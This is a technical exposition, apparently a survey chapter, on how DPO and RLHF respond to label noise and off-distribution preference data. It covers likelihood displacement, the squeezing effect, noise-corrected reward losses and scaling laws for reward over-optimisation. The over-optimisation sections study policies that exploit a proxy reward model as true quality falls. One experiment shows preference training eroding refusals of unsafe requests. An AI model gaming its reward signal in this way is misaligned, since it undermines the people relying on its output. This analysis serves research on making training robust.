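The paper illustrates this with a toy model, a three-layer network that maps four prompts to probabilities over ten responses. Four responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the data. Each prompt has one best response, and each pair compares it with another response drawn at random from the same batch. To imitate on-policy data, the chosen and rejected responses all start with a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs of DPO, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose at first and those of the rejected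 responses fell. Later, the chosen responses also became less likely, and the two unseen responses became more likely.

The toy model also simulates off-policy data by starting responses at a probability of 0.02. When chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the best responses peaked at about 0.6, and little probability leaked to the unseen ones. *3D-Properties* explains that the rejected responses then have further to fall before their derivative explodes. It also reports that, in experiments with larger models, rejected log-probabilities declined most slowly for on-policy pairs. But the toy comparison is confounded. If all eight compared responses start at 0.02, the two unseen ones must start with the remaining 84% between them, against 4% in the on-policy case. Training on the toy model also revisits the same pairs hundreds of times, whereas a language model typically sees each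 pair only a few times.

The derivative argument has a gap because training changes probabilities only through the logits. The derivative of a response's probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which is tiny when π is tiny and so cancels the growth of the derivative in the original argument. Ma and colleagues start from the same lopsided ratio and call it the root cause of DPO's weaknesses, but under their own theorem, DPO moves the logits of the chosen and rejected responses by equal and opposite amounts. An appendix to *3D-Properties* likewise finds that single-token gradients are on the same scale for both responses.

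A weaker version of the argument holds, because surprising tokens do get larger updates. Raising or lowering a token's log-probability moves its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.999 for a token at 0.001 and 0.1 for a token at 0.9. A response made of surprising tokens therefore gets a push up to ten times as strong per token as one the policy predicts easily, and the difference adds up over a few hundred tokens. The influence of an off-distribution rejected response is large but finite. The push on it also has no natural end, since its log-probability can always fall further.

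Ma and colleagues also simulated how DPO updates a policy when the preference data doesn't match it. They placed 100 possible responses on a line, with the policy concentrated around one point and the preferences favouring another. When they drew pairs uniformly from the whole line, DPO's strongest updates fell on responses outside the range between the two points, sometimes far from both. When they drew pairs from the policy's own distribution, DPO's updates resembled those of a comparison method modelled on RLHF. The simulation shows the direction of updates, not the quality of a trained model, but it fits the idea that a mismatch wastes much of the gradient on responses that matter little.

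### Pushing down an unlikely token

Language models choose one token at a time, and here a rejected response can have an effect out of all proportion to its probability. Suppose that at some point in a response, the policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.099 and 0.001. A gradient step of size one against the last token lowers its logit by 0.999. It also raises each of the other logits by that token's own probability:

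| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.099 | +0.099 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |

Token 1 gains 0.10 in the first step, although token 4 had a probability of only 0.001. Almost all of the gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Rejecting an output the policy almost never produces concentrates probability on the outputs it already favours. Probability spreads out when the rejected output is a common one. For example, a step of the same size against token 1 would lower it to 0.59 and raise tokens 2 and 3 to 0.28 and 0.13.

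DPO also has a chosen response, and the squeezing cancels where the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for both tokens because they share a softmax. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes that term, so DPO raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the pair prefers token 3 to token 4 in the example, a unit step raises the probability of token 3 from 0.099 to 0.23 and lowers that of token 1 from 0.70 to 0.60.

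But two responses share a context only until they first differ. Suppose the chosen response is "The answer is 132" and the rejected one is "I make it 121". The terms cancel at the first token, where the policy picks between "The" and "I". Only the rejected response has tokens after "I", so nothing offsets the downward push on them. The squeezing effect therefore arises at positions that only the rejected response reaches. If that response is off-distribution, many of its tokens there are unlikely, and pushing each one down raises the probability of the token the policy would most likely have written instead. The policy seldom reaches those exact positions, so the harm must come through shared parameters, which carry the change to similar contexts.

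The pair weight does little to limit the update at first, because it starts at 0.5 even if the rejected response has a probability of $10^{-40}$. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives". It argues that the rejected response's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large even when the loss on the pair is small.

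*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also identifies the downward push on rejected responses as the cause. In its analysis, this push makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It helps to distinguish the squeezing effect from likelihood displacement, although the paper treats them as the same thing. Squeezing describes where probability goes at a token position. Likelihood displacement occurs when the probability of the chosen response falls while its margin over the rejected response grows, and it can happen even when the normalising terms cancel.

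### Likelihood displacement

Jian and colleagues give the condition for a single pair. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the policy's parameters. After one small DPO step on the pair,

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y_w) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in } \log \pi(y_l) \;\propto\; g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The first term in each expression comes from the push on the response itself, and the second from the push on its partner. The chosen response's log-probability falls when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one by 7.5.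 The margin grows by 7 units times β, so the loss decreases.

An off-distribution rejected response tends to have a long gradient, because its tokens are surprising, so moderate similarity is enough. Two nearly identical responses can meet the condition with only a small difference in length. Jian and colleagues followed both expressions while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, and the first expression changed from positive to negative along with it. (They also claim that the rejected response's probability always falls by more than the chosen one's. This is true of log-probabilities only. In the example above, if the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.0001, the chosen one loses far more probability.)

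The fullest study of the phenomenon is by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, who coined the term. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained on one prompt at a time with responses of one token each. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset in which the model has to say whether it agrees with a statement. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and averaged the largest drop in the chosen token's probability over ten runs:

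| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that the network uses to represent tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with a hidden vector that represents the context. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that direction.

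A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the token vectors for "Never", "No" and "Yes" are −2, −1 and +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so the update raises the hidden value. When it has risen by 1, the logit of "Never" has fallen by 2, that of "No" has fallen by 1 and that of "Yes" has risen by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, but the same thing happens whenever the two responses share most of their meaning and the difference between them points toward another response.

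For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues condense their theory into a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes before each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass over the data. Its derivation treats hidden vectors as free parameters and sets a set of varying coefficients to one, so Razin and colleagues tested the score in practice. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking.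 The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, and at low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the fall. CHES also tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because the sum over the rejected response then has more terms, so for filtering they use a version normalised by length.

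In one safety experiment, displacement made two models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most such requests before training. Each preference pair contained two responses sampled from the same model, with refusals preferred to non-refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the preferred one. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on test prompts. Breaking the ties at random made little difference, so a poor tie-breaker does not explain the result.

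These were on-policy pairs. When Razin and colleagues instead used the benchmark's "gold" responses, which came from a range of other models and had human labels, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop. Refusal rates rose when they kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the drop returned. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Displacement thus depends on how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. Sampling from the policy can make it worse, because a policy that strongly favours one kind of answer often produces it twice. Razin and colleagues add that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

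Pairs can also interfere with one another. Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of another response similar in meaning, while lowering that of the rejected one. When they trained on many pairs, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell. They attribute this partly to opposing updates on related responses. Their theorem on single updates leaves out such effects. Under it, the probability of any response absent from the data stays exactly the same, which cannot be true of every absent response when the total probability of the compared responses changes.

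### Coverage

What a policy learns about a response depends on whether the training pairs include anything like it. Theorists express this as coverage, a comparison between the distribution μ that produced the training responses and the policy π that training may lead to. A common measure is the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

If the fitted rewards have an average squared error of e on responses from μ, their average squared error on responses from π is at most C times e. Suppose a style of answer makes up 0.1% of the training responses and the trained policy uses it half the time. Then C is at least 500, so an average squared error of 0.01 on the training responses allows an average of 5 on the policy's responses. If the style is missing from the data, C is infinite and the training error doesn't limit the error on the policy's responses.

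*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference training in terms of coverage, and Razin and colleagues list it among works whose guarantees for DPO require sufficient coverage. The coverage needed depends on which policies training could reach. In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. When β is 0.1, raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one half adds a penalty of about 0.97 in reward units, so training favours the change only if it increases the reward model's expected score by more than that. The data therefore mainly needs to cover responses that the policy could produce while staying close to the reference model. DPO's loss has no such penalty for responses outside the pairs, so a comparable guarantee from the loss alone requires the pairs to cover everything the policy could come to produce.

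A good response that is rare in the data gets only a small update. In the analysis of Kim and colleagues, the update to a response is proportional to how often it appears in the pairs, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the policy implies. A newly copied policy implies 50% for every comparison, so a response that truly wins 90% of the time has a gap of 0.4. If that response appears in 1% of the pairs, its update is a tenth of what it would be at 10%. Excellent responses that appear in none of the pairs get no direct update, which is why Kim and colleagues recommend adding better responses to the data and refreshing it as the policy changes.

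Developers can also narrow the gap by first fine-tuning the model toward the data, as Rafailov and colleagues advise. Xu and colleagues tried a version of this with Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of pairs labelled for safety and helpfulness. DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF. Helpfulness also improved. They credit the smaller distribution gap, but imitating safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the smaller gap may account for only part of the gain.

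### Whether foreign chosen responses get any gradient

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *P2-DPO* that a chosen response far outside the reference model's distribution gets no gradient at all. They argue that as the reference model's probability for the response approaches zero, the response's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, goes to infinity, so the margin Δ does too, and the pair weight σ(−Δ) goes to zero. They conclude that off-policy training is highly inefficient for the most informative responses.

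Zhang and colleagues' argument assumes that the reference model's probability for the chosen response shrinks while the policy's stays fixed. In ordinary DPO the two probabilities start out equal, so even a chosen response with a probability of $10^{-60}$ has an implied reward of zero, and its pair has the usual starting weight of 0.5. If anything, the gradient is larger than usual, because each surprising token contributes strongly to it. Their claim that DPO cannot learn a response the reference model would never generate holds only if the response's probability is exactly zero.

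The weight can vanish later, though, and for an off-distribution response this may happen long before the policy would be likely to generate it. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, for a total of −600. If training raises the average to −2.75, the total rises by 50 to −550. With β at 0.1 and the rejected response unchanged, the margin is 5 and the weight has dropped to 0.007, so the pair has almost stopped contributing while the chosen response is still very improbable. A fall of 50 in the rejected response's log-probability, with the chosen response's unchanged, would produce the same loss and the same weight.

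Saturation can exist from the first step only if the policy and the reference model differ at the start. They differ, for example, when a developer fine-tunes the policy on the chosen responses but keeps the older model as the reference. If fine-tuning raised a chosen response's log-probability by 50 more than the rejected response's, the weight at the first step is 0.007, and Zhang and colleagues' claim is nearly right for that pair. If the developer also uses the fine-tuned model as the reference, the margin starts at zero.

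## When a reward model stands between the labels and the policy

In RLHF, the policy trains only on responses it has just written, so wrong labels and off-distribution responses in the preference data can harm it only by distorting the reward model's scores.

### What random flips do to the scores

A reward model trains with the same loss and pair weight as DPO, except that Δ is now its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The earlier results on the average push and on memorised labels therefore still apply. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The labels then favour A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With ample data, the fitted reward gap is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, about half the log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 that clean labels would give. A still scores higher, as it would at any noise rate below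 one half.

The effect of the smaller gap depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Smaller gaps don't change that choice as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gaps. Its optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. If β is 0.5 and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 2.20 gives the better one 98.8% of their combined probability. If flipped labels shrink the gap to 1.05, its share falls to 89%. Dividing all rewards by 2.1 has the same effect on this optimum as multiplying β by 2.1, so flipped labels act like a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. The equivalence is only approximate, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally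 more than small ones.

Some developers rescale the reward model's scores before using them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from human comparisons of short video clips, normalising the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation. Rescaling undoes the shrinkage that all score gaps share, but it doesn't correct shrinkage that varies between gaps, and it magnifies any random errors in the scores.

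The claim that flips preserve order holds for two responses that annotators compare directly, and for a whole set if they compare every pair equally often, but it can fail for responses linked only through others. Suppose A's true reward is 4 above C's, and annotators compare the two directly. B's is 3.5 above C's, but the data links them only through D, which is 2 below B and 1.5 above C. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted gap is 1.32 between A and C, but 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79 between B and C. A reward model that fits these comparisons exactly ranks B above A, although A is better. Most preference datasets compare each response only once, so reward models depend heavily on such indirect links, though a real network also generalises from the responses' text.

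### The Unbiased Reward Model loss

If developers know the noise rate, they can build it into the reward model's prediction. When labels flip at rate η, the probability that a label agrees with the reward model's ranking isn't σ(Δ) but (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss of Wang and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{URM}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

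With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. In the example above, a reward model trained with η set to 0.2 recovers the full gap of 2.20 from labels that favour A 74% of the time. The pair weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+a} - \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

which peaks at Δ = ½ log a and falls towards zero on both sides. At η = 0.2, the weight is 0.30 at Δ = 0, reaches its peak of 0.33 at Δ = −0.69, and has dropped to 0.12 at Δ = −3, where the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.95. Pairs that the reward model misranks badly, many of which carry wrong labels, thus lose most of their pull. A variant called α-URM multiplies the loss by a constant so that the peak weight is 1.

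Christiano and colleagues used this idea in 2017, before it had its current name. They assumed that a human answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are wrong, which gives a flip rate of 5%, and their loss is the URM loss with $a$ at about 0.053, apart from a constant. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the comparison. The correction limits the loss on one label to −log 0.05, or about 3, whereas without it a single careless answer on an obvious pair can produce an unlimited loss.

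Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still has the right optimum when the true noise rate is lower than the assumed one, and they recommend $a = 0.8$ as a default for α-URM, which corresponds to 44% noise. But the proof assumes that people would agree unanimously if the labels were clean. With $a = 0.8$, the reward model can only predict label frequencies between 44% and 56%, so any preference that appears in the labels more than 56% of the time has an infinite optimal reward gap. A 65% preference and a 99% preference then have the same target, which preserves the direction of the preference but not its strength.

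To test the loss, Wang and colleagues had a supervised fine-tuned model write 20 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and GPT-5 compared it with the fine-tuned model's default output. The header shows the percentage of preference labels flipped, in addition to the noise already in HH (the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue data) and TL;DR. The rRM rows show the reward-model version of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction.

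| Model | Loss | HH 0% | HH 20% | HH 40% | TL;DR 0% | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| | rRM | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 68.6 |
| | URM | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| | α-URM | 82.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 | 83.4 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
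| | rRM | 65.7 | 62.5 | 52.1 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 64.7 |
| | URM | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| | α-URM | 66.9 | 61.6 | 57.9 | 82.9 | 79.2 | 68.9 |

With Llama, the ordinary reward model loses 2 or 3 points at 20% flips and about 10 at 40%. Shrunken gaps can't explain any of this, since best-of-20 ignores them. The losses must come from reward models that put responses in the wrong order, because they had too few pairs to average out the flips or because they memorised some of them. (Wang and colleagues trained for three passes through the data.)

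URM's gains are largest when 40% of the labels are flipped, ranging from 3 to 14 points. Smaller differences are less reliable, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 prompts, and because each corrected loss was reported at the best of three settings at every noise level while the ordinary loss had nothing to tune. URM also helped on HH when Wang and colleagues concentrated the flips on close pairs. At an average flip rate of 40%, Qwen's win rate was 54.6% with URM and 46.0% with the ordinary loss.

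### Responses unlike those the reward model learned from

As the policy trains, its responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. If other models wrote the training pairs, the policy's responses differ from the start. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when both prompts and responses resembled its training data, but only 65.69% after the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random words are a crude imitation of a different writer, but the result shows that changing the responses alone can lower accuracy.

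*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, says that prompts from outside the reward model's training distribution often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. They also left out mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered the score on AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, by 2%. They found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, were more robust to unfamiliar responses.

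Even when a reward model's accuracy drops by only a few points, a few overrated responses can influence the policy far more than their share of the test errors suggests. Training raises the probability of the responses that score highest, and these include some that the reward model overrates.

### Over-optimisation

If training continues to raise the reward model's score, true quality can stop improving and then decline. The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the initial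 policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A - B\log d)$$

where $A$ sets the initial gain and $B$ the later decline, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n the peak is at $d = A/2B$. Larger proxies had a smaller $B$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Going through the same data four times instead of once changed nothing, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.

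Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that $A$ and $B$ have separate causes. If a score equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, selecting for high scores partly selects for error. When the true reward and the error have equal variances, only half of each gain in score is real. The true reward still rises, but more slowly, which lowers $A$. They attribute the decline, $B$, mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores where length no longer helps. Their gold labels contained no noise. Random flips would add to the first kind of error, and foreign responses would add to the second.

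In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop sooner. This result may depend on the experimental settings. If it holds, the shrinkage from random label flips may help a run that would otherwise have gone past its peak gold score.

The same pattern appears in policies trained on rubric scores, which measure how well a response meets a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on medical questions, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training rubric's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

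How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence from the reference model. Moving further than about log M adds risk without adding gain. They tested the part about $M$ with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and their curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. When they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% disagreed with the gold ranking, it still explained about 95%.

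This law may explain why best-of-n selection tolerates noise well. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, 300,000 comparisons are worth about 12,000 clean ones, by the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule. Taken at face value, the law predicts that this would reduce the gain by only 14%, and that flipping 20% would reduce it by only 4%. These estimates combine two approximations, and the noise in the experiment was a milder kind, concentrated on close pairs. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They selected or reweighted responses from the model that had written the training pairs, which leaves out most of the distribution problem.

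### Whether this route withstands bad data better than DPO

According to Ma and colleagues, it is widely acknowledged that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They attribute this mainly to the reward model's ability to generalise. A good argument for this is that a reward model that memorises a flipped pair misjudges two particular responses, which the policy may never write, whereas DPO changes the policy itself when it memorises the same pair.

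Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, add a second reason. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward that DPO trains, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, using the same data, loss and starting models. Ordinary reward models usually ranked responses more accurately after paraphrasing or translation. They compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens, so what it learns from one response may not carry over to a paraphrase. Ordinary reward models may also cope better with noise, because random flips average out only across pairs that the network treats as similar. The experiment did not test this, since it varied the test responses and not the labels. In new domains, such as mathematics and code, the implicit rewards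 did as well or better.

The direct evidence on label noise is thin. Wang and colleagues applied the same flips to both routes, and the ordinary losses gave these win rates at 0% and 40% added flips:

| Model and data | DPO | Reward model, best-of-20 | Reward model, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4 → 69.8 | 80.0 → 69.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 → 56.1 | 79.4 → 69.1 | – |
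| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4 → 58.2 | 63.4 → 43.9 | 55.0 → 48.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 → 54.5 | 81.3 → 63.3 | – |

With Llama, best-of-20 loses about 10 points and DPO about 16. With Qwen, the losses are similar, and on HH best-of-20 loses more. But best-of-20 is a mild test of a reward model. Its KL divergence from the model that generated the candidates is only about 2 nats by the usual formula, log 20 − 19/20, so the reward model seldom has to score the strange responses that a long training run can produce.

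In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged when used to train a policy with PPO. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

The only trained policy in the table lost 6.5 points, far fewer than DPO's 17.2, but its win rate had little room to fall. It was 55.0% with the original labels, below the 58.2% that DPO reached with 40% of the labels flipped. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and they sampled only two. In its usual form, GRPO then divides by the spread of the scores, which with two responses leaves only the information about which one scored higher. A run of this kind therefore can't show the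 effect of shrunken rewards, and a better-tuned one might gain more from clean labels and lose more to noisy ones. With URM, the trained policy fell from 60.3% to 56.5%, so correcting the reward model helped the policy too.

Over-optimisation occurs with or without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also get worse when they move too far from the reference model, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits their win rates well. The comparison by Xu and colleagues, which favoured RLHF, was more about coverage than wrong labels.

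A reward model protects least against consistent bias. Once it has learned the annotators' preference for long answers, reinforcement learning can push the policy towards answers longer than any in the data. DPO has no separate reward model to give a higher score for each further increase in length. Experiments that only flip labels at random cannot reveal this difference.

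## How much label noise costs: the controlled experiments

The average push and the stopping margin describe only the training updates. To measure how label noise affects the quality of the finished policy, researchers corrupt a known share of labels they trust and train on the result. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind for language models.

### The first damage curves

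Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model for each dataset, TL;DR and Anthropic-Helpful, to provide labels without errors. The policy was the 770-million-parameter T5-Large. After supervised fine-tuning, it generated eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the gold scores and added one of three kinds of noise (random flips, errors on close pairs or a noisy scorer) at rates of up to 50%. Then they ran DPO with β at 0.5. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the DPO-trained policy's response above the supervised fine-tuned model's. They repeated each setting 5 to 10 times.

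This design avoids most off-distribution responses by sampling from the model that DPO starts from. It also uses the same gold scores for the labels and the win rate, so at 0% noise the labels contain no errors by the standard of the test.

Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's abstract includes only the larger figure, which people often quote as if it applied at every noise level. Someone deciding whether to clean a dataset from 25% noise down to 15% should expect to gain less than 10 points of win rate.

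At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat its starting point on more than half of the prompts. At 50%, where labels carry no information, it won on fewer than half, so training made the policy worse.

The late bend arises partly because the number of pairs needed to offset random flips at rate η grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Going from 10% to 20% noise multiplies this number by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40%, or from 40% to 45%, multiplies it by 4. If every entry in TL;DR's training split served as a prompt, there were about 370,000 pairs. By this rule, they were worth about 60,000 clean pairs at 30% noise and 3,700 at 45%.

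The win rate itself probably adds to the bend, because the same loss of quality lowers it more when the policy's advantage over the baseline is small. Suppose that advantage varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If it averages 2, losing half a unit lowers the win rate from 98% to 93%. If it averages 0.5, the same loss lowers the win rate from 69% to 50%.

### Why the three kinds of noise did equal harm

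At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about the same damage. This is surprising, because an error on a close pair favours a response that is nearly as good. Gao and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the rate of noise and not its type, but the way they set the rate may explain the result.

Reaching 40% noise on TL;DR with the stochastic model required a temperature of 3.9, at which the label is wrong 44% of the time for a gap of 1 in gold reward and 32% of the time for a gap of 3. This is close to uniform flipping. At 20% noise, the temperature is 0.9 and the two error rates are 25% and 3%. The kinds of noise therefore differ most at low noise rates, where noise does little damage, so the experiment would have had trouble detecting a difference between their effects.

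### Stronger regularisation did not help

Gao and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, did not reduce the damage, and on TL;DR it made results worse under random and stochastic noise. More dropout, which switches off a larger random share of the network's units during training, lowered win rates significantly. (Filtering out doubtful pairs worked better for some kinds of noise.)

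The result for β fits the earlier analysis. The stopping margin does not change with β, so a larger β shrinks what the policy learns from correct and wrong labels alike. The failure of dropout suggests that memorised labels were not the main problem here, though dropout can also hurt by slowing learning.

### A theorem about when noise is harmless

The experiments on T5-Large show that accuracy can hold up under a good deal of noise, but they don't show for which datasets. Im and Li address this with a theorem about a simpler task, in which the right answer to each prompt is one of two tokens, such as "Yes" or "No". The model turns the prompt into an embedding, the vector in its last hidden layer from which it computes the next token. The embeddings of "Yes" prompts form one cluster, and those of "No" prompts form another. Labels flip at random with probability η.

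Two properties of the clusters matter: the angle between their mean directions, which Im and Li write as 2φ, and how tightly each cluster gathers around its mean. They measure tightness with γ = 2κ/d, where κ is the usual concentration parameter for points on a sphere and d is the number of dimensions. This γ is unrelated to the temperature in the stochastic noise model. In high dimensions, a typical embedding lies about 86 degrees from its cluster's mean when γ is 1/8 and about 66 degrees when γ is 1.

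The theorem covers training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Suppose the clusters are far enough apart and the noise rate satisfies

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where N is the number of training examples. Then, with high probability, the share of new examples on which the margin favours the wrong answer is at most a constant times $e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))}$. For embeddings with thousands of dimensions, this is practically zero unless γ is small. Noise below the threshold therefore does almost no harm.

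A lemma in the proof gives a constant of 3/2 for the O-term, which shows the scale. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is 36% noise if γ is 1 but only 9% if γ is 1/4. Raising the threshold to 36% at the lower γ takes over 100,000 examples. In general, for loose clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,(1-2\eta)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 20% to 40% noise multiplies it by 9, and halving γ multiplies it by 4. These numbers are what the proof needs for its guarantee, so training may well succeed with fewer.

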